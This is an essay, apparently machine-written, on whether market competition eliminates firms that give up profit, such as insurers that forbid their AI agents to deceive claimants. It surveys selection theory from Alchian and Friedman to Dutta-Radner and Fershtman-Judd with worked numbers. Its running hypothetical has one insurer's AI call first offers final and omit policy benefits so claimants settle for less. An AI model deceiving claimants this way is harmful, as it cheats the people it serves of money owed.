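# When market competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit

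## What market selection means and how it bears on ethical users of AI

Market selection is the process by which more profitable firms gain market share while less profitable ones shrink or close. Economists have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain why firms might end up behaving as if they maximized profit (chose the available action with the highest expected profit), even if their owners do not know how to or have other goals. The idea now also applies to companies that hand work such as sales and claims handling to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks under written instructions. A company can put ethical rules into those instructions. If some firms tell their agents never to deceive customers and their rivals do not, will competition eliminate the firms with that rule?

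Whether honest firms survive competition matters to more people than their owners. If honest firms disappear, their customers end up with dishonest ones anyway, and a manager can defend deception by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will". This argument, which we call replacement logic, holds only if competition works quickly and reliably enough.

Suppose two insurance companies each have revenue of $100 million a year and use the same AI to read claim files, talk to claimants and propose settlements. One company, the restrained firm, forbids the AI to mislead claimants. The other, the unrestrained firm, gives no such instruction, and its AI sometimes describes a first offer as final or fails to mention a benefit that the policy includes. Some claimants then settle for less than the insurer owes them. The restrained firm pays such claims in full, so its cost of restraint is an extra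 $2 million a year, or 2% of revenue. This figure is an assumption, and it supposes that the unrestrained firm faces no fines or lawsuits and loses no customers over bad treatment. If those losses were large enough, the cost of restraint would be negative and the restrained firm would be more profitable.

### What a margin can absorb

Whether $2 million a year threatens a firm's survival depends on its profit margin, which is profit as a share of revenue. Profit here can mean accounting profit, which is revenue minus the costs in the firm's books, or economic profit, which also subtracts the return investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. If the owners of each insurer have $100 million invested in it and could earn 8% elsewhere, its economic profit is its accounting profit minus $8 million.

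Suppose the unrestrained firm reports a profit of $13 million, of which $5 million is economic profit, a margin of 5%. The restrained firm reports $11 million and has an economic margin of 3%. Its owners earn less than they could, but still more than they would elsewhere, and nothing forces them to change the rule or close the firm.

However, a 5% margin tends to attract new insurers (entry), which win customers by cutting premiums. When profits are poor, firms close or move to other lines of business (exit), and premiums recover. In the textbook case, this continues until the typical firm's economic profit is zero. The unrestrained firm now reports a profit of $8 million, and its investors have no reason to move their money. The restrained firm reports $6 million. It has no economic profit left to cover the cost of its rule, so its owners bear that cost by earning 6% where they could earn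 8%.

Even then the restrained firm is solvent and can pay its bills. It comes close to failing only when its accounting profit also turns negative. Losses then reduce its retained earnings, the profit it has kept from earlier years, and once those run out it needs outside funding.

Real insurers have been in all of these positions. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, reports in *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) that insurers of cars, homes and business liabilities earned 14.1% on revenue in 2025 but only 4.7% in 2022. In *Best's Special Report* (2026), the rating agency AM Best put the sector's return on equity in 2025 at 14.97% and its cost of equity, the return investors require, at 8.18%, so the sector earned a large economic profit.

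From 2016 to 2025, the yearly returns on owners' capital that NAIC lists, which it defines slightly differently from AM Best, average about 7.8%. They fall below the 8.18% cost of equity in seven of the ten years. The comparison is rough, because the cost of equity may well have been lower when interest rates were low, but it suggests that the industry's economic profit over a full cycle is not far from zero. A restrained insurer could easily pay for its rule in a year like 2025, and would be wise to save some of the money for a year like 2022.

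Health insurers have had less room to absorb extra costs. NAIC's *U.S. Health Insurance Industry Analysis Report* (2026) reports that their accounting margin fell from 3.8% in 2020 to 0.4% in 2025. An extra cost of 2% of revenue would have turned the average insurer's 2025 profit into a loss of 1.6%. The margin rose to 4.5% in the first quarter of 2026 (NAIC 2026), but it had also been 3.1% in the first quarter of 2025, and the margin for that full year was still only 0.4%. Margins vary just as widely outside insurance. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026) shows a net margin of 1.32% for grocery retailers, against 9.74% for the US market as a whole.

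Negative economic profit in a given year is also common. *Data Update 6 for 2026*, by the finance scholar Aswath Damodaran (2026), compared returns with required returns for some 48,000 companies around the world and found that only 29% earned more than their cost of equity. He cautions that one year's earnings make young, growing firms look worse than they are. Even so, a great many companies earn less than their investors could get elsewhere without immediately going out of business.

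The 2% cost puts the restrained insurer at a disadvantage only because its rival does not pay it. If every insurer in the market followed the same rule, premiums would settle about 2% higher and each would earn the normal return. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, an early and influential statement of market selection, compared business to a race that the relatively fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". He judged a firm by its whole position relative to its actual competitors, so a restrained insurer that spends $3 million less on administration than its rival comes out ahead despite following the rule. The AI cannot provide that advantage while both firms use the same one. Damodaran expects tools that every competitor can buy to lower costs for all of them, after which price competition passes the saving on to customers.

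### Elimination, adaptation and imitation

The phrase "competition drives out honest firms" can describe different events. Suppose that 50 insurers in a market are restrained today and only 10 are in ten years. The count would be the same whether the cause was elimination, adaptation or imitation. In elimination, the other 40 shrink away or close without ever dropping their rules. In adaptation, all 50 stay in business, but 40 delete the rule after a run of poor results. In imitation, the 40 are doing well enough, but they see an unrestrained rival doing better and copy its instructions.

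Elimination can change an industry without changing any firm in it. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce. But firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs, so more of them survive and the industry's average use of labour falls. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two ways in the literature that firms are eliminated. A firm that finances itself uses up its retained earnings, or investors refuse a firm new capital and perhaps withdraw what they have already invested. The restrained insurer reports an accounting profit of $6 million, which is $2 million less than its investors could earn elsewhere, so its economic margin is minus 2%. Because it still makes an accounting profit, it would have trouble with investors before it ran out of retained earnings.

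A firm with the wrong conduct can escape both routes and survive through "the addition of resources from outside", as Milton Friedman acknowledged in the 1953 passage that became the standard reference on the subject (quoted in Organizations and Markets, *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, 2007). A rich owner could provide such resources by adding to the insurer's capital every few years.

A firm adapts by learning from its own experience, which may be hard to interpret here. Alchian pointed out that trial and error leads toward higher profit only if a firm can tell a successful trial from a failed one, and he doubted that businesses often can. The insurance figures support his doubt. Property and casualty insurers' return on revenue varied between 4.7% and 15.6% within a decade, largely with storms, prices and investment gains. An insurer that dropped its honesty rule in a calm year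 and saw its profit jump would learn very little about the rule. It would learn more by applying the rule to a random half of its claims and comparing the two halves.

Practices can also spread by imitation, without any firm losing money. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful enterprises seem to have in common, because under uncertainty they have few other guides. They can end up copying practices that did not cause the success. If the unrestrained insurer prospers because of its low-cost back office, a rival may copy everything it does, including its deceptive claims instructions. Restraint could spread in the same way if a restrained insurer prospers for unrelated reasons.

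Adaptation, imitation and elimination can all leave claimants receiving the same misleading letters, but adaptation and imitation require someone inside the firm to decide to change. An owner who would rather earn 6% than mislead claimants can watch a rival earn 8% every year and keep the instructions as they are. Only elimination removes that owner, because a firm can lose its customers or run out of money without the owner's consent. The argument that competition must defeat ethical restraint, whatever anyone wants, therefore depends on elimination. Evidence that many firms abandon their principles under pressure does not establish that argument.

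### Error and preference

A firm may earn less than it could because it does not know better, or because its owner wants something else more. The theory of market selection was mostly developed for the first case. Alchian starts from incomplete information and uncertain foresight. He grants that "varying and conflicting objectives" move people in business, but sets them aside and considers only positive profits. Friedman allows a firm's behaviour to result from "habitual reaction, random choice, or whatnot", as Organizations and Markets quotes him. The later work that Blume and Easley survey examines whether markets favour investors whose beliefs are correct, so the expected losers are people who have misjudged something. An insurer that forbids deception knowing the full cost belongs to the second case, because it has not misjudged anything.

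Part of the theory applies whether a firm forgoes profit by mistake or on principle. A shortfall of $2 million is the same whether it comes from a bad forecast or from conscience, and Alchian says outright that the reasoning behind a firm's success is irrelevant to its survival. But owners respond differently in the two cases. An owner who has made a mistake wants to know about it, so information can correct much of the error and few firms have to fail. Information won't correct a shortfall that the owner knowingly accepts.

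That owner may also be willing to pay for honest claims handling by consuming less. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) models firms that each have one owner, who divides the firm's revenue between personal consumption and reinvestment. Which firms last depends on their rates of return and on their owners' discount factors, the weight each owner gives to the next period relative to this one, but not on what the owners like to consume within a period. In the good years, the unrestrained insurer makes a profit of $13 million and the restrained one makes $11 million. If their owners take out $5 million and $3 million respectively to live on, both reinvest $8 million, and neither firm outgrows the other. Keeping up this way gets harder when margins are thin, because the restrained owner has less to give up.

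Economists have studied at least one costly preference in this way. Alchian and his colleague Reuben Kessel treated discrimination by employers as a taste that the employer pays for, because turning away good workers or customers lowers profit. According to the biography of Alchian on Econlib, an online economics library, they expected more discrimination where owners do not bear that cost, for instance in utilities that have already reached a government cap on profits. An insurer in that position could treat its claimants honestly without losing profit. The argument is awkward for anyone who likes its original use, because it also implies that owners in a competitive market lose profit when they act on costly scruples.

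It may be hard to tell whether an actual firm's restraint reflects a belief about profit or a real preference. An insurer may forbid deception because its managers believe that honest insurers keep their customers longer. If they are right, selection favours the rule. Otherwise the rule is an error, and the firm will probably drop it once an analyst measures its cost. A rule based on a real preference for honesty is more likely to last, but only while the people who hold that preference control the firm.

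The oldest view is that competition leaves only firms that maximize profit or come close to it. Later theorists have described markets in which firms can survive without maximizing profit, and finance researchers have identified conditions under which traders who misjudge the market keep their wealth. Writers who directly address ethical conduct disagree about whether competition erodes it or leaves it intact. They differ on how much restraint costs, how fast selection works, whether AI would make it faster, and whether owners, investors or customers will bear the cost.

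## The case that competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit

The oldest view rests on three texts that Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman published between 1950 and 1953. Economists often cite them together, but their claims differ in strength. An insurer that earns 6% on its capital while its rival earns 8% could survive on Alchian's account, but Enke and Friedman would expect it to fail eventually.

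### Alchian's travellers

Alchian started from a problem with the idea of maximizing profit. A manager who does not know the future has to choose between actions that each have a range of possible results. Suppose one action has the higher expected profit, meaning the average over its possible results, and the other carries less risk of a large loss. Alchian thought it nonsensical to ask which of the two maximizes profit. The manager can prefer one range of results to the other, but cannot know which action will earn more. Alchian did not think that choosing the highest expected profit solved the problem, because an average leaves out the risk.

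He therefore looked at results instead of aims. Firms survive if they realize positive profits and disappear if they make losses. To show the effect of this test alone, he imagined thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has fuel. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that soon only the travellers on it will still be moving. Those travellers were only lucky, though onlookers might call them wise. If suppliers then move the fuel to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

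In the case of the two insurers, the road corresponds to a firm's conduct and the fuel to its profit. The example shows that selection can work on people who don't intend to maximize anything, but it doesn't show that the survivors are on the best road. If a second road also had fuel but was twice as long, travellers on it would still arrive, only later. Similarly, the restrained insurer seems able to stay in business with an accounting profit of $6 million, even though its rival reports $8 million.

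Alchian recognized this limit, writing that positive profits are a weaker requirement than maximum profits and complaining that economists confuse the two. He also pointed out that the successful actions can only be ones that firms have tried. How common a practice becomes depends on both the chance that a firm tries it and the chance that it survives once tried, and firms may never try the best one. He warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the optimum "may be pushing his luck too far".

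Later readers often credit Alchian with a stronger claim than he made. Econlib summarizes his argument as saying that the surviving companies are those whose managers came close to maximizing profit, by luck or by design. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value his article as a defence of maximization, while evolutionary economists welcome it as the revival of their own approach. The *Special Issue Introduction* in Strategy Science (2017) is closer to his text when it calls his claim "much milder" than Friedman's.

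Alchian did not think that a firm's long survival proves its conduct sound. He borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. So a restrained insurer's survival for a century is weak evidence that honesty is profitable, unless one also knows how many insurers started with the same rule and failed.

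### Enke and Friedman make the claim stronger

Enke's 1951 article set a stricter standard for survival than Alchian's 1950 article. Enke argued that in the long run, firms in active competition survive only if they "almost or completely" optimize their position and earn "the normal profits necessary for survival" (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey). He made an exception for isolated monopolies.

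To earn a normal profit, a firm must do more than avoid losses. It must also match the return that its investors could get elsewhere. Once new entrants have brought premiums down, the restrained insurer still makes money but falls short of that return, so its investors have no reason to renew their funding. Enke argues that even profitable firms eventually fail under competition if they do not maximize profit.

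Alchian had considered this step a year earlier and rejected it. He wrote that equating positive profits with maximum profits under perfect competition hides the difference behind "a very implausible assumption". Their disagreement is partly about facts, since it depends on how close a given market comes to perfect competition. Property and casualty insurers in the United States made a large economic profit in 2025, so they were far from the case Enke described.

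Friedman wrote in 1953 to defend a method. Critics objected that real managers do not calculate marginal cost and marginal revenue (what one more unit would add to cost and to revenue), as textbook firms do. Friedman replied that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the complicated mathematics of the table, because he would not be an expert if he could not get roughly the same results by some other means. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they maximized their expected returns, because otherwise they would be unlikely to stay in business for long.

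Friedman also described how this happens. A business whose habits happen to agree with profit maximization "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", in the passage that Blume and Easley quote, while other businesses tend to lose resources. In his version, selection therefore works through growth as well as failure. Firms that do not maximize profit may never fail, but those that do earn the money to expand, and after enough time they have most of the market. This is the most serious form of the argument for the restrained insurer, because its market share could shrink even if it never made a loss or went bankrupt.

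Friedman relied less on selection than on the many occasions when economists had used the maximization hypothesis and found nothing to contradict its predictions. This evidence supports the hypothesis as an approximation. Economists might correctly predict how insurers respond to a new tax even if one insurer in ten gives up 2% of its revenue on principle, so successful predictions are weak evidence of whether that insurer can last.

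### Penrose on biology, Winter on habits

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that Alchian's argument relied on an analogy with biology. She thought organisms and firms had too little in common for the analogy to explain anything, because people run firms deliberately. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, shows that she was also worried about the analogy's political implications. Explaining the growth of firms by laws of nature, she wrote, "diverts attention from the importance of human decisions and motives" and gives the process an "aura" of inevitability. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest" and compared it to growing a perfect rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

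Penrose's political worry applies directly to replacement logic. A manager who says that some other insurer would deceive the claimants anyway is treating a decision as if it were beyond anyone's control. Her point about purpose is a weaker objection to Alchian. His example of travellers who stop when they run out of fuel does not depend on a comparison with plants, and he said he was not denying that people in business pursue goals. Blume and Easley also find the biological analogy rough (they ask what the economic counterpart of a species would be), but their proofs use only budgets and rates of return. Penrose later softened her view and praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

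Sidney Winter raised a more technical difficulty in 1964 when he asked under what conditions selection would produce the behaviour of profit-maximizing firms. His 1964 and 1971 work leads to three requirements.

Selection can spread a practice only if the firms that profit from it keep using it. Friedman said that anything could cause a firm's behaviour, even chance, but chance does not meet this condition. If an insurer drew its claims policy by lot every January, a profitable year would give it more capital but would not improve its policy for the next year.

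Successful firms also have to expand. If the owner of the more profitable insurer spends all its profit on a yacht, the insurer's market share stays the same. And the rules that did well in the past have to work again when similar conditions return. An insurer may grow during years of calm weather because it keeps a small claims staff, and then be unable to cope with the next hurricane.

### Growth from retained earnings

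Richard Nelson and Winter built a model in 1982 in which these requirements hold. As Blume and Easley describe it, all firms have access to the same technology, prices stay fixed, and firms grow by investing their retained earnings. Because prices are fixed, the decision rule that is most profitable today remains so. Firms that use it accumulate earnings fastest and come to dominate the market, and in the long run the industry looks as if every firm maximized profit.

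Suppose the two insurers each start with $100 million of capital and reinvest all their profit, with the unrestrained firm earning 8% a year and the restrained one 6%. After 37 years, they have about $1.7 billion and $860 million. The restrained firm is half the size of its rival, but it has grown more than eightfold. As long as prices stay fixed, a less profitable firm can lose its share of the market without ever shrinking, which is not elimination in the usual sense.

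In a real market, prices fall as firms expand. Nelson and Winter knew that this could change which rule is most profitable, but they did not model the whole economy. Blume and Easley did in 2002. They split the selection argument into two claims: that competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit, and that the economy ends up like a textbook market in which every firm maximizes profit. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had already doubted the second claim in 1957. He argued that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should model the selection rather than just assume its result.

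In the first version of their model, each firm has a single owner, who consumes some of its revenue and spends the rest on inputs. The inputs become products for sale in the next period. Owners foresee prices correctly, but they cannot borrow, lend or invest in anyone else's firm, so a firm can grow only out of its own revenue.

Let β be an owner's discount factor and R the revenue that one more dollar of inputs brings in next period. A higher β × R makes waiting more attractive, so the owner reinvests more and consumes more later. To compare the owner k of a less profitable firm with the owner h of a more profitable one, Blume and Easley take this ratio for every period and multiply the results together:

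(β of k × R of k) ÷ (β of h × R of h)

If the product shrinks towards zero over time, so do k's consumption and k's share of all retained earnings. Because the economy's resources are limited, h's consumption cannot grow forever, so the gap between the two owners' consumption can widen without end only if k's falls towards zero. Given a poor return, k's best choice is to consume the firm's capital gradually. Owner k does not go bankrupt in the process.

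With equal discount factors and the insurers' returns, the ratio is 1.06 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.98 in every period. If both owners reinvest the same fraction of revenue, the restrained firm again falls to half its rival's size in about 37 years and to 15% in a century. But once the unrestrained firm has most of a market that is not growing, premiums settle at a level that just maintains that firm's size, and the restrained firm now shrinks in absolute terms, by nearly 2% a year.

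A small difference in patience can reverse the outcome. If the restrained owner has a discount factor of 0.97 and the unrestrained owner one of 0.95, the restrained owner has 0.97 × 1.06 = 1.028 and the unrestrained owner has 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026. The firm that maximizes profit then disappears, although extremely slowly. Blume and Easley find another exception where each of two firms is the only producer of a good that consumers cannot do without. Neither firm can drive out the other, however badly the other is run, because the price of either good would rise without limit as its supply approached zero.

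The first result supports Friedman, as long as owners are equally patient and firms compete with the same technology. The second claim fails even if every firm maximizes profit. In one example, consumers want two goods together, such as bread and butter, and each of two firms makes mostly one of them. In a version where the goods are strong complements, efficient production requires the bread firm to buy about 53% of all inputs. If it has the money for 60%, bread becomes so plentiful that its price collapses, and the firm's revenue pays for only 40% of inputs in the next period. Bread is then scarce and expensive, so the firm's share rises to 81%, before falling to 33% and rising again to 91%.

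These swings never die out. Every period the economy makes too much of one good and too little of the other, so a different mix could make some people better off and nobody worse off. The owner of the bread firm can see a loss coming but has no other firm to put the money in. Because firms invest their retained earnings, capital goes to those that did well last period rather than to those that will do well next period, as efficiency requires. If consumers could substitute one good for the other more easily, prices would move less and the swings would fade until production reached the efficient mix.

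A second example has four firms with different technologies.

| Firm | Bread from one unit of input | Butter from one unit of input |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. If 30% of firm 4's inputs went to firm 1 and 70% to firm 2, they would produce 0.335 of bread and 0.73 of butter, which is more of both than firm 4 produces. A similar split of firm 3's inputs would also produce more of both goods. Yet when the two goods are strong enough complements, only firms 3 and 4 remain in the long run. Gains and losses compound, so a firm that gains 50% and then loses 50% is left with three quarters of its capital. Firms 1 and 2 are more specialized and lose more from swings in prices.

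Blume and Easley note that firms 1 and 2 would win if they merged, because a single owner could move capital between the two technologies. As separate firms, they cannot re-enter the market. In simulations where only firms 3 and 4 were in business, a newcomer with firm 1's better technology lost its money even if it started with a third of all the capital.

None of this protects the restrained insurer, which uses the same AI as its rival but earns less with it. But it does weaken a common defence of the rival, that the firms that survive in an industry must be the ones that make the best use of its resources.

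Blume and Easley then let owners lend to each other and invest in any firm. If all investors foresee returns correctly, none of them funds a firm that earns less than the best available return, so such firms never operate and selection has none to remove. If investors disagree, selection acts on the investors, and a less profitable firm survives as long as its investors keep their wealth. In one example, an investor who expects the prices that would hold if everyone judged correctly competes with another who always puts an eighth of his savings into an inferior technology. The first ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than 99.94% of it, because his forecasts go wrong once the other's money moves prices. That result depends on a specially chosen rule for dividing the first investor's money, and other rules restore the expected outcome. The example still shows that a capital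 market does not guarantee the removal of less profitable firms.

### What the argument needs

The argument that competition will eliminate the restrained insurer needs all of the following conditions.

1. Some firm must try the more profitable conduct. This is easy to meet here. One insurer that leaves the honesty rule out of its AI's instructions is enough.

2. Firms must keep to their conduct. A written instruction stays the same until someone edits it, so the restrained insurer meets the condition as long as its owner holds firm. If the owner gives in after a few bad years, claimants lose the protection of the rule, but the cause is adaptation and not elimination.

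3. The same conduct must stay more profitable as conditions change. Misleading claimants might add $2 million a year in quiet times and then cost far more after a hurricane, when thousands of policyholders compare their letters and a regulator starts asking questions. The yearly advantage has to be large enough to pay for such episodes.

4. The more profitable firm must use its advantage to grow. The condition fails if the unrestrained owner consumes the extra $2 million every year, or if the restrained owner is patient enough to make up for the lower return.

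5. Competition must be strong enough to remove economic profit. Until premiums have fallen far enough to leave the unrestrained insurer with only a normal return, the restrained one can still satisfy its investors.

6. Customers must treat the two firms' products as interchangeable. They probably will if they cannot tell in advance which insurer will handle a claim honestly. If some of them can tell and care about it, the restrained insurer is selling something that its rival does not offer, and it may be able to charge for it.

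7. Nobody may keep making up the shortfall from outside. An owner or investor who adds $2 million a year would let the restrained insurer reinvest as much as its rival for as long as the money lasts. The sum is 2% of the capital in the firm, which a wealthy owner could afford for decades.

8. The difference in profit must last long enough to outweigh luck. One large fraud or one badly priced line of business could easily cost either insurer $10 million, as much as five years of restraint. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens that the *Special Issue Introduction* summarizes, persistent luck can leave less skilled firms ahead of more skilled ones. Profit maximizers are not safe from chance either, since Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, prove that an entrepreneur who maximizes expected discounted dividends is sure to fail eventually.

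## The case that the survivors need not be profit maximizers

Friedman expected firms that maximize profit to gain resources and the others to lose them. Dutta and Radner reach almost the opposite conclusion by asking how much of its earnings a firm should keep. Other economists have found exceptions in markets with only a few firms, where a firm can gain an advantage by harming its rivals or by visibly committing itself to a goal other than profit.

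### A reserve with a ceiling

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm starts with a cash reserve. Its earnings are random but positive on average, and the owner can withdraw money for himself and his investors at any moment. Whatever he does not withdraw stays in the reserve, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of these withdrawals, discounted at the market rate of interest.

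Leaving a dollar in the firm makes failure less likely but delays the owner's payment. While the reserve is small, the added safety is worth more to the owner than being paid sooner. Each further dollar adds less safety, and at some level, which Dutta and Radner call the barrier, the owner gains nothing by leaving in another. The policy that maximizes profit is therefore to withdraw nothing while the reserve is below the barrier and to withdraw everything above it.

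Under this policy the reserve never exceeds the barrier. Each time it reaches the barrier, a long enough run of losses could exhaust it before it recovers. This may be very unlikely any one time, but the reserve keeps returning to the barrier until the firm fails, so the firm is certain to fail eventually. The result also holds if the owner can choose between ventures with different risks, as long as none is riskless and extra capital brings diminishing returns.

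A firm that lets its reserve keep growing has a chance of never failing. Its reserve rises on average, and the higher it gets, the longer the run of losses needed to exhaust it. If the firm pays out nothing, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2μx/σ²)

where μ is its average yearly earnings, σ is their volatility (the standard deviation of a year's earnings) and x is the starting reserve.

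Once competition has removed economic profit, the unrestrained insurer earns $8 million a year on average and the restrained one earns $6 million. Suppose that both have a volatility of $16 million and a reserve of $32 million above the level at which regulators would close them. If both keep all their earnings, the unrestrained insurer survives with probability 1 − e^(−2), about 86%, and the restrained one with probability 1 − e^(−1.5), about 78%.

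If the unrestrained insurer follows the profit-maximizing policy instead, its chance of survival is zero, and the restrained insurer has much better prospects. But that advantage comes from thrift, and an equally thrifty rival that misleads its claimants has better odds still. The restrained insurer would need a starting reserve of about $43 million to reach an 86% chance of survival.

For a firm that pays a steady dividend, the formula holds with the dividend subtracted from μ. A dollar spent on restraint therefore reduces the chance of survival as much as a dollar paid to shareholders. An unrestrained insurer whose owner takes out $2 million a year also has a 78% chance of surviving. If both owners took out $4 million a year, the chances would fall to 63% for the unrestrained insurer and 39% for the restrained one.

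Restraint that lowers a firm's expected profit can still make the firm more likely to survive if it makes earnings steady enough, because survival depends on average earnings relative to their variance, σ². Suppose deceptive letters occasionally lead to a large court award. The unrestrained insurer still averages $8 million a year after paying these awards, but its volatility is $20 million. Its chance of surviving is 72%, against 78% for the restrained insurer. Restraint improves the odds of survival whenever the unrestrained insurer's volatility exceeds about $18.5 million.

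### Why investors might fund a cautious firm

Dutta and Radner argue that a firm can hold on to some of its cash and still attract investors, because investors only need to receive the market return and many firms could pay more than that. Suppose a firm run for maximum profit would pay out $1.25 in present value for each dollar invested, while the market requires $1. The founder can give investors 80% of the dividends that the maximizing policy would pay, which are worth the required $1, and leave the other 20%, his own share, in the firm. By the time the maximizing firm would have run out of money, this one may well have a reserve left. From then on it pays a fixed dividend below its average earnings, so it might last forever.

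This works only if the firm has a surplus for the founder to give up. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, competition for funds would leave no surplus, and investors would finance only maximizers. Dutta and Radner accept that the selection argument holds in that case, but any delay in copying restores their own result.

A restrained insurer that earns 6% where investors require 8% has no surplus either. To have one, it would need another advantage worth more than $2 million a year, such as cheaper administration. A large reserve might also attract a buyer who would delete the rule. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model but expect that the threat of a takeover could limit how much a firm hoards.

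### How long failure takes and what counts as maximizing

A firm that is certain to fail can still last a long time. With the insurers' numbers and an interest rate of 5%, Dutta and Radner's equations give the unrestrained insurer a barrier of about $67 million and an average life of about 110 years. At 10%, future dividends are worth less, so the owner withdraws everything above $46 million and the firm lasts 26 years on average. If the restrained insurer's owner also maximized dividends within the limits of the honesty rule, that firm would last about 55 years at 5%, half as long as its rival.

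Dutta and Radner conclude that when new firms enter every year, eventually "practically all of the surviving firms will not have been maximizing profit". Firms that never fail accumulate, while maximizers eventually fail about as fast as new ones enter. But this process could take a very long time. Suppose that each year ten maximizers enter, with an average life of 110 years, along with one firm that never fails. The number of maximizers settles at about 1,100. The firms that never fail need 1,100 years to match that number and more than 100,000 years to make up 99% of all firms.

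Even if most surviving firms do not maximize profit, they might not hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

One could also object to calling an owner who lets the firm run out of money a profit maximizer. Dutta and Radner considered defining profit as the present value of earnings, but a firm that maximized that would never pay its investors anything. Nelson and Winter did equate profit with earnings, and Dutta and Radner concede that in a fully rational version of that model the market must select profit maximizers. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define profit.

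Dutta and Radner's definition seems better for owners who want an income, but it makes the firm's failure matter less. An owner who has collected dividends for a century can use them to found another insurer with the same AI and the same instructions, and claimants would notice little difference. The theorem undermines Friedman's inference from survival to maximization, but it gives no reason to expect deceptive claims handling to disappear.

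*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) starts instead from the premise that maximizers all act alike. If one ferry is sound and another leaks, every rational passenger boards the sound one. If that ferry happens to sink, they all drown, while some irrational passengers are safe on the other. In Kuhle's model, firms repeatedly choose between two technologies, one of which usually does better but sometimes does worse. Firms that always choose the usual winner are eventually all eliminated together, but some of the firms that choose at random always survive. Similarly, unrestrained insurers could all be eliminated together if they used the same deceptive script and a court ruled against it.

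However, any single firm that chooses at random is very unlikely to last. If the better technology wins nine times out of ten, a maximizer has a 12% chance of lasting twenty rounds, while a firm that tosses a coin each time has a chance of about one in a million. Some of Kuhle's random choosers always survive because he assumes infinitely many of them.

### Earning less but staying ahead of rivals

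Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the others' profits. Such a firm can engage in what Schaffer calls "spiteful" behaviour, which lowers its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits by more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

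Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both choose the output that maximizes profit given what the other makes, each produces 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 900. If one firm expands to 45 units while the other stays at 30, the price drops to 25. The expanding firm now earns 675, which is 225 less than before, while its rival's profit falls by 450. If both firms grew by reinvesting their profits, the expanding one would gain market share.

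If both firms care only about staying ahead, each has a reason to produce more as long as the price exceeds the cost. They end up producing 45 units each, with a price of 10 and no profit.

Schaffer, in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that the strategies that survive selection in a finite population are spiteful. But a firm would have little to gain from spite in a market with a thousand small firms, because its extra output would barely affect any particular rival.

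An honesty rule usually lowers an insurer's relative profit, because it costs the restrained insurer $2 million and takes nothing from its rival. The rule could help the insurer survive through Schaffer's mechanism if the insurer published a comparison of the two firms' settlement letters and this cost the rival more in lost business than the insurer spent on the rule and the campaign. But an unrestrained firm can do the same with false rumours, because selection on relative profit rewards harm to competitors whether or not they deserve it.

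### Committing to something other than profit

In Schaffer's cases the deviating firm gives up some profit, but a firm can earn more than a maximizer if its rivals see what it is committed to and change their behaviour. *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, traces this idea to articles by Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987), who argued that owners may delegate decisions to managers so that the firm competes more aggressively.

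Suppose the first firm in the example commits to producing 45 units, and the second knows this before choosing its own output. The second firm then does best by making 22.5 units. The price is 32.50, so the committed firm earns 1,012.50 and its maximizing rival earns 506.25. If the rival does not know about the commitment and keeps making 30 units, the committed firm earns only 675.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, describe how an owner who wants only profit might make such a commitment by paying the manager for a mixture of profit and sales. A manager with a sales bonus produces more, as if each unit cost less than it does, and a rival manager who knows about the bonus produces less. Owners in their model set the contract before they know demand or costs, so ordering a fixed output would prevent the manager from adjusting to them.

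The rival's owner can offer the same kind of contract, and in equilibrium both do. Each firm then makes 36 units and earns 648, less than if neither owner had offered a bonus. But an owner who went back to rewarding only profit while the other kept the bonus would earn even less.

| Situation | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Both maximize profit | 30 and 30 | 40.00 | 900 and 900 |
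| First makes 45, second does not react | 45 and 30 | 25.00 | 675 and 450 |
| First commits to 45, second reacts | 45 and 22.5 | 32.50 | 1,012.50 and 506.25 |
| Both owners reward sales | 36 and 36 | 28.00 | 648 and 648 |
| First owner drops the sales bonus | 24 and 42 | 34.00 | 576 and 1,008 |

Fershtman and Judd find that the incentive to depart from profit maximization vanishes as the number of firms grows. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, the incentive changes direction, and owners discourage sales instead of rewarding them. They do this because a manager who is known to want high prices encourages the rival to raise its prices too. Both firms then earn more than two profit maximizers would.

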